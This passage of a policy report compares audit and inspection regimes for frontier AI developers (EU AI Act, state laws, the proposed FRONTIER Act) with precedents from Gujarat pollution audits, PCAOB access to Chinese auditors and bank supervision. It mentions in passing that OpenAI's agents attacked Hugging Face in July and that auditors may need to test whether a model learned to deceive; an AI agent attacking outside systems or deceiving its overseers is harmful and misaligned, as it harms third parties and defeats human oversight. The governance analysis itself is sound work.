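| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required | Developers report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
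| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No audit required | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Internal use, as far as the framework covers it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Compliance and, at the largest developers, adequacy | Internal use; emergency orders can halt training | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

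### The European Union

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means and ask for source code.

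Article 101 allows a fine for refusing of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which favours a fast-growing company. If turnover triples in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1% of this year's.

The Act is strict about access and consequences. The developer doesn't choose the evaluator, and if an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require safeguards or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The findings go to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little. The Act's main weakness as an audit law is that the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, so a developer that expects evaluations to be rare may not prepare for one.

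The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides for more routine outside testing. It is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the full process. It can also do so if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer first decides whether an exception applies, although the Commission can question its reasoning.

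The EU's rules cover part of the training process. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must consider risks that arise during development, and the Code calls for lighter tests at intervals along the way. But the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal research could argue that the Act didn't cover it.

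### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and disclose how far outsiders took part in their tests. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that takes complaints about them, but it would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

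A bill before the New York State Senate would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. The developer would hire the verifier, who would check only whether the developer followed its own framework.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Its definitions and structure are otherwise close to those of the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

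A developer can't lawfully refuse the Illinois audit, but it picks the auditor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. Even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would cover only 3% of the gap in the base case. This comparison probably understates the law's force, because a large company that openly defied a statute would alarm its customers, investors and other regulators. The fine's small size matters more when it is unclear whether the developer has broken the law, for example when it interprets the scope narrowly or hands over documents late.

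Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from relying on developers' own accounts to independent verification. But the developer can still weaken its framework before the audit.

The framework must address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers will also send the emergency agency regular summaries of those risks, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An auditor could therefore check whether a company restricts its own staff's use of an unreleased model as promised. She could examine training in the same way, but she would have nothing to audit on checkpoints or reward environments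 if the framework contains no commitments about them.

No state has yet punished anyone under these laws for refusing an audit. Illinois's audit requirement hasn't taken effect, and the other two states' laws don't require audits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but because California's law has no audit requirement, we can't learn from that case what the penalty for refusing one would be.

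### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require two kinds of inspection. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had complied with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate.

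Suppose a developer promises in its framework to halt training only if a model can shut down a national power grid unaided, and a checkpoint can shut down a city's grid. The compliance auditor has to report that the developer kept its promise, while the IVO can report that the promise was too weak.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can check forecasts of either in advance, and an assessor who expects a model to cure several diseases could accept a sizeable chance of disaster. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the same model, so a developer would have more grounds to complain about an adequacy finding than about a compliance finding. A compliance audit avoids this difficulty, but only by letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

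An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any material limits on that access. Each day of refusal counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that denied its IVO access for 100 days could owe up to $0.1 billion, the whole gap in the base case. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

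The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials could have the department review an excessive redaction. The rules for the compliance audit are less clear. One clause sends officials only the redacted report, while another entitles the department to an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts.

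The developer could still rewrite its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Rewriting it would help the developer less than in Illinois, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and the IVO would judge the new version.

After an adverse report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. The bill doesn't directly order the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, but rules the department has yet to write could make some of them mandatory.

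The strongest consequence is an emergency order. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and extend the suspension with renewable orders of up to 90 days. Fines would be $10 million a day, so a developer would have to defy an order for 150 days before they reached the $1.5 billion it saves in the base case. Executives who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry them more than the fines.

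An order requires a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A fault that an auditor finds early in a training run may be serious without posing an impending risk. The secretary couldn't yet stop the run on this ground, even though stopping early would cost the least.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). There may soon be two versions. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed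 to her changes. He says Republicans hope to pass the July version before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

### Who should appoint the assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay a licensed IVO. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing IVOs will keep improving their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. The bill would give IVOs a reason to be strict, because an IVO that approved a model later found to be unsafe could keep its licence only if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy.

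Losing a client may still worry an IVO more than losing its licence. Suppose a strict report carries a 30% chance of losing a $5 million contract, while a lenient one adds a 1% chance of a disaster that ends the licence. Strictness costs the IVO an expected $1.5 million. Leniency costs it more than that only if the licence is worth over $150 million. (These figures are invented too.)

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developer-chosen verifiers for this reason. The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, though it also leaves an honest but careless IVO with little to lose except its licence.

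Some states have tried to reward certification instead of punishing refusal. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from injury lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. The institute writes that the bill failed this session, though accounts conflict. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets up to five IVOs issue certificates, which help a company in court without fully protecting it. In the payoff model, legal protection raises T, so the developer is more willing to be certified. But it also lowers L, because victims can no longer sue, so the developer has less reason to fix a fault discovered later. Connecticut's partial protection reduces that problem.

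An agency could instead assign assessors, as Anthropic's June framework suggested. An assessor that didn't depend on the developer for its next contract would be freer to displease the developer. Random assignment would also make it harder for officials to send hostile auditors to companies they disliked. But developers would have less control over who saw their secrets, and a newly assigned team would need time to learn how the company worked.

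Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions whether private assessors are necessary. The American government uses them to check cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so she argues that government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. They would also have classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. Hiring would be difficult, since the people best qualified to assess frontier models often work for the developers, which pay more than the government.

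MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November. Under the bill, the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models and information about their training, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. Developers would find it hard to pressure the NSA, but the agency works in secret, so the public might learn little from its reviews.

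The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have a financial reason to assess developers carefully, because it would have to pay the victims if it missed a fault. If it were too strict, the developer could switch to another insurer. And if developers couldn't operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal would work like a regulator's power to stop a training run.

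Insurance is less suited to the largest disasters. If a policy pays up to $2 billion and an accident causes $40 billion of harm, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $38 billion. Insurers also have almost no past claims to base prices on. They might police ordinary failures well, while government or assigned assessors dealt with the dangers that could ruin any insurer.

### Whether the laws changed what developers did

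Most leading Western developers signed the EU Code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act applied to all these companies whether or not they signed. Signing gave them an easier way to show compliance, so it is weak evidence of how willing they were to be bound.

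OpenAI and Anthropic promised little more than the minimum in the frameworks they wrote for governments to enforce. Yet both companies have given evaluators such as METR access that no law required. The prospect of stricter laws might explain why.

Developers' lobbying shows more clearly which terms they object to. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June 2026, and Khan reproduces much of it. The company proposed annual outside audits of compliance with frontier safety requirements, including a developer's own framework. It also proposed a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could only recommend changes, not "approve or block deployments". OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. It was willing to accept an audit against a standard it largely writes, but not a government power to block its product, which could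 cost it much more. Anthropic published its framework eight days later and accepted that the government could block a model, so the two companies did not share a position on this power.

Industry groups have fought some state laws without success. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto the law that contains the IVO pilot. The governor signed the law.

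The Illinois legislature had finished with SB 315 by 29 May. Four days later, OpenAI published a blueprint that named the bill as one of its models, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism", as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also notes. OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July, so the attack can't explain why the company accepted annual compliance audits. The prospect of state laws is a likelier reason, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

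The promises of employee-like access came in September, after the attack, and no statute required them. Two months later OpenAI signed much narrower agreements. In this small sample, the duties lawmakers imposed were modest, but developers can't drop them on their own, as they could the larger promises prompted by the incidents.

The FRONTIER Act was also in draft before the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version on 4 June, which a safety group already thought too weak. The incidents may well have encouraged OpenAI to back the bill's audit mandate in September and Trahan to strengthen the bill in November. But by then Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in an election in which AI was a major issue, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the incidents.

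### Too few auditors

Khan points out that very few people are qualified to audit frontier AI. But the work needn't take many. METR's study of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half staff for eleven weeks. If an adequacy assessment took four times as much work and six developers each needed two a year, fewer than 30 full-time people could do them all. The difficulty is finding 30 who understand frontier training, have no financial ties to the developers, and will work for what auditors can pay. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the NSA review bill, adds that outside testers lack the necessary security clearances.

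A shortage of auditors can let developers avoid an audit. Under the EU Code, a developer that searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator can proceed without one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin no sooner than a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If the department licensed nobody, because it lacked either good applicants or the will to license them, the duty would never begin. The bill does provide for an annual report to Congress on the market for IVOs, so legislators would learn of the problem.

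### Deadlines that let a model ship

Both OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would let a developer release a model if the government missed its review deadline. The bill gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If an agency could review 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, eight would be released without review. Those eight would be the ones submitted when the agency was busy, and they might include the most dangerous models. A developer could also time its submission for a busy period to avoid review.

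Developers have a fair reason to want a deadline, because without one an agency could block a model by doing nothing and never give reasons. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An agency could also use a short list of warning signs to decide which models to review first, so that any it did not get to were more likely to be harmless.

### Federal preemption

A developer has less reason to prepare for a state audit if Congress might cancel the requirement first. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that federal law will override SB 315 before audits start in 2028, it will halve the penalty it expects.

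Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but the July text covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date.

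Khan warned in June that a federal law might override state rules before their replacements were working. The July bill would risk this because nothing in Section 9 delays the preemption of state rules, while developers would have at least a year to publish the new federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California might no longer be able to enforce SB 53's framework rules, and developers wouldn't have to publish a federal framework until 2028. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties were in force.

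Trahan's revision would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws those are. The Illinois audit could be hard to classify. It covers more companies than the federal assessment would, including some too small to need an IVO, but it tests only compliance, while the federal assessment would test adequacy. A court might take years to decide which is more protective.

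Companies have a legitimate complaint about paying for several overlapping audits. Matt Schruers, who runs the industry association that opposed the Connecticut law, says the aim should be a consistent national approach rather than preemption for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States could address much of this complaint by accepting one another's audits, which should satisfy a developer that mainly wants to avoid duplication.

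The Trump administration has also pressured states over their AI laws without a new federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Republican state legislator wrote the bill, so the dispute is not simply partisan.

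### Moving training abroad

A developer can't escape most of these laws just by moving its computers. The EU's duties apply to a model sold in Europe wherever the company trained it. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer doing business in American interstate or foreign commerce, and its emergency orders would bind the developer's affiliates too. To avoid the rules, a company would also have to give up its customers in those markets. Withholding a model from one market is easier than moving, and a developer might do it if the audit cost more than the sales were worth.

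Training abroad would still make inspections harder. American officials couldn't simply enter a data centre in another country, and a foreign government might forbid the company to hand over records. American officials could make handing over those records a condition of selling in the United States. That would work on a company that depended on American customers, but not on a foreign developer that gave its model away for anyone to download.

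## What enforcement did in other industries

Nobody has yet seen how a frontier developer behaves when the law compels it to accept an audit. But researchers or officials have recorded some of what happened after rule changes brought stricter inspection to Indian factories, Chinese companies listed in New York and large American banks.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure what leaves their chimneys and drains. The state's High Court created this system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Among other safeguards, an auditor could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

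Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many pollution audit reports were false. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. The auditors therefore disclosed at most about one in eight breaches.

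The researchers then ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants over 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
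- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors became much more honest, as the table shows. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to independent engineers | 19% | 14% |
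| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't simply attract better ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because of lower water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

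The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For a plant less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. In the payoff model's terms, honest auditors raised the chance of an adverse finding for every polluter, but plants cleaned up only where ignoring the finding carried a heavy penalty. Without the threat of closure, the reform might have made reports accurate without reducing pollution.

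The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses, because plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses. The parts probably depend on one another. An assigned auditor whom nobody rechecks could still take a bribe, and a rechecked auditor who needs the plant's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund. A government that adopted only a fund like that, or only random assignment of AI auditors, therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

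The reform also did nothing about plants that refused audits. In the first year, 30% of the plants under the new rules and 26% of the others filed no audit report, although they could be closed for not filing. Some of these plants had shut down or disputed that the rules covered them, but others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. Making auditors independent doesn't ensure that audits happen if the regulator tolerates missing reports.

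Rechecking could work even better for AI in one respect, because a checkpoint stays the same and a second auditor can test exactly the same model as the first. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest engineers can get different readings at the same chimney. Deciding what to measure is harder for AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the statistical method. Auditors can be paid a bonus for accuracy only if their findings can be checked against a correct answer. That is possible for the computing power a training run used, but not yet for whether a model learned to deceive. Auditors paid to agree with a second opinion on deception might learn to give the conventional answer.

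Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. If only three organisations could audit a frontier training run, and two had long relationships with the developer, choosing one at random would change little. The methods for testing waste water stayed the same throughout the experiment, while a test for AI models can become obsolete between training runs.

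### China and the American audit regulator

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It must inspect such firms around the world, but authorities in China obstructed it for years, as Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022) explains. The authorities cited national security and confidentiality, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Chinese firms delisting risk eases with US audit data access*. Chinese companies kept raising money from American investors during those years.

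Milder measures achieved little. In 2013 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities agreed to share documents for investigations, but the PCAOB later complained that it received too few. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle a case over documents withheld from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fine was small for firms of their size, and they feared that handing over the documents would break Chinese law.

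In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented a large part of its sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the act, a company could lose its American listing if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Secures Full Access to Inspect Chinese Audit Firms*.

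In August 2022, China signed an agreement promising the PCAOB access to audit work papers and staff at any firm the board chose, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB Signs Agreement with Chinese Authorities, Taking First Step Toward Complete Access* (2022). The board planned to have inspectors at work by mid-September to "put this agreement to the test", as its chair, Erica Williams, says in Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains ‘complete access’ to audit firms in China*. In December the PCAOB announced that it had gained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier findings to the contrary.

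The threat was credible largely because the Act required the SEC to ban trading once the PCAOB had reported three years of blocked access. Had the ban been optional, China might have expected a president or regulator to back down, since delisting would also have hurt American shareholders. The PCAOB made its first such report in December 2021, and the SEC began naming companies the following March. The Senate had already voted to shorten the period to two years, which Congress did in December 2022. Borneo Bulletin reports that about 200 companies were at risk.

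The first inspections covered KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. The PCAOB examined four audits at each firm and, in reports published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four at KPMG Huazhen and three at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Such a deficiency means the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB tends to choose risky audits, and it noted that poor results are common when it first inspects a country. Eight audits are too few to establish how widespread the problem was, but they suggest that secrecy had hidden some careless work.

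Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes Williams as saying the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in crediting a law that strengthened her agency. China also had other reasons to compromise in 2022, as its economy was weak and shares in its technology companies had fallen steeply. Vice-Premier Liu He had already promised in March to support overseas listings. However, those shares fell partly because of fear of delisting, so the two explanations overlap. No comparable country refused access without facing the same threat. Still, China gave way within two years of the Act after resisting for more than a decade, which makes the Act the most likely main cause.

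Some companies avoided the pressure by leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw. Their withdrawal may have made it easier for China to open the remaining audits to inspection. If a similar AI law banned sales of unaudited models, a developer could keep its most sensitive model for internal use and avoid the audit.

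An automatic market ban would suit AI in other ways. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer for refusing access. A law could instead block the sale of any model whose training an auditor couldn't inspect, without an official having to decide when to act. Training runs last a few months, so the deadline would have to be weeks rather than three years. The rule would also need an exception for when auditors fail to turn up, so that developers aren't penalized for a shortage they didn't cause.

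In the Chinese dispute, a government refused access, and the companies that stood to lose their listings could do little except lobby that government. An American AI developer would itself decide whether to grant access and suffer the penalty for refusing, which should make the threat of a penalty more effective. A Chinese developer might again be caught between two governments. It could also give up its American customers, as PetroChina gave up its listing.

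The PCAOB's inspectors had detailed auditing standards to apply, and AI has no equivalent. But the inspectors checked auditors' work rather than judging for themselves whether each company was sound. An inspector of AI auditors could likewise check whether the auditors had examined the promised checkpoints and had evidence for their conclusions, even if nobody could be certain that the model was safe.

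### Examiners inside banks

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who come from agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). At large American banks, these examiners meet staff, read internal documents and follow daily operations. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wrote in an opinion article for the newspaper Al Bayan that they judge how well managers control risk as well as whether the paperwork is complete.

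Bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, replace managers or, in extreme cases, close it. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and law school dean, lists these powers in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. Obstructing an examination is also a crime. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal could investigate and report but couldn't stop a training run. Hill thinks that if a company chose its evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore them, they would look much like an internal compliance department. That comparison is too harsh for Anthropic's terms with METR, which let METR publish unfavourable findings. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased AI models, agrees that evaluators have no veto but says they can at least force a developer to make an informed decision.

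The Federal Reserve's experience suggests how much the veto matters. Before the 2008 crisis, examiners often recorded problems as "observations", which banks were free to ignore. Two former officials say in Zawya's *Wall Street banks push Fed to future-proof supervision overhaul, sources say* that the crisis revealed banks had mostly ignored them. The Fed abolished observations in 2013 and relied on "matters requiring attention", which can lead to formal enforcement and fines if the bank doesn't fix the problem. The officials were speaking from memory and gave no figures for how many observations banks ignored, but their account matches what the payoff model predicts when D is larger than L.

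In October 2025 the Fed brought back observations, which carry weaker consequences than matters requiring attention, and reserved the latter for material financial risks. Banks welcomed the change and tried to keep the consequences weak by asking for written assurances that supervisors wouldn't later upgrade an observation just because a bank had done nothing about it.

Banks have a legitimate complaint about trivial findings. According to Zawya, Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open matters requiring attention when it collapsed in 2023, most of them unrelated to its failure. In its review, the Fed also blamed supervisors for acting too slowly on the weaknesses they had found. The bank's failure therefore supports having examiners raise fewer issues and enforce fixes sooner.

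There is decent evidence that supervision makes banks safer. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to run its supervision, cites research finding that closely supervised banks have steadier income and fewer loan losses while remaining just as profitable. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so in 2020 Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared them with banks of similar size that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and didn't grow more slowly.

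John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a federal office that supervised savings institutions and moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff didn't follow, and institutions in its district then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. The move was unrelated to those institutions' behavior, so the difference is good evidence that fewer examinations caused the extra risk.

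### Secret findings and captured examiners

Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its supervisory rating. This secrecy encourages managers to speak frankly and prevents one bad finding from starting a run. But customers and investors can't respond to findings they don't see, so the pressure to comply comes almost entirely from the regulator. If the regulator is lenient, outsiders may not notice until the bank fails.

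Regulatory capture is the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it oversees. The New York Fed supervised several of the institutions at the centre of the 2008 crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. Staff he interviewed, some of whom used the word "capture", described excessive deference to banks, a fear of speaking up, and examiners who didn't pursue problems forcefully.

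The New York Fed then recruited more specialists and reorganised its bank teams, and officials in Washington took more control over the supervision of the largest banks. Two episodes suggest that the old habits persisted. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its investment office. The Fed's inspector general later found that New York examiners had planned years earlier to examine that office but never did. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 after she refused to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded colleagues treating the bank gently. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

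The record doesn't show whether regulatory capture in banking diminished after 2008. Examiners' ratings of banks are secret, and Congress introduced stress tests and other new rules during the same years, so safer banks wouldn't prove that examiners had become tougher.

The regulator's financial conflict of interest was clearer in the case of Washington Mutual, which became America's largest bank failure in 2008. The bank's fees provided 12% to 15% of the income of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to a Senate investigation, the agency's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years but failed to make it fix its lending. Congress later abolished the agency. An AI assessor would depend even more on each client. If six developers funded it equally, each would provide about 17% of its income. Faculty, an evaluator owned by Accenture,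 raises a similar concern because Accenture has wider business with Anthropic.

Leniency can have more innocent causes. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained some of the difference, and a lack of resources explained a little more. An AI evaluator might go easy on a developer because it shares the company's view of the technology or has too few staff to challenge it.

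Job offers corrupted PCAOB inspections in the 2010s. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and some KPMG partners used the lists to improve the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Unannounced checks on AI auditors would need safeguards against similar leaks, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group.

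One common safeguard is to rotate examiners before they grow too close to the company they examine. The OCC limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes suggests three for AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has no rotation requirement for its case managers. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) raised this concern again in June. Rotation has a drawback when examiners need a long time to understand a company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated industries.

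Rotation doesn't help when the pressure comes from the top of the agency. In Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, several people say the Fed sidelined some examiners after banks complained about them to Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision. Bowman, who has also cut staff, says she wants examiners to concentrate on real financial risks. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports that the FDIC's chairman makes a similar argument for a new rule that narrows what examiners may criticise. Examiners who have watched colleagues lose assignments will probably hesitate to raise major problems as well as minor ones, though supervision may improve if they drop the minor ones. A government AI examiner would be just as exposed to a change of administration, while a private evaluator such as METR would be less exposed.

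Bank regulation offers a useful precedent for handling AI developers' secrets. In July 2026 regulators said they would limit how much highly sensitive information they copied and stored, use alternatives such as reading it at the bank, and tell banks within 72 hours if data was compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An AI auditor could similarly inspect training records on the developer's own computers. This would make theft less likely, though the developer could watch what the auditor opened.

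Bank supervision also weakens the argument that an audit can't be binding until its subject is fully measurable. Examiners use capital ratios, but they also make banks correct poor risk management, which they identify by judgment. AI evaluators, however, lack the long record of failures that bank examiners can learn from. In 2009 alone, 140 American banks failed, and each failure gave supervisors a chance to see which warnings had mattered. Agencies also have thousands of trained examiners and can replace one who becomes too friendly with a bank. There is not yet a comparable pool of people who could take over from METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic.
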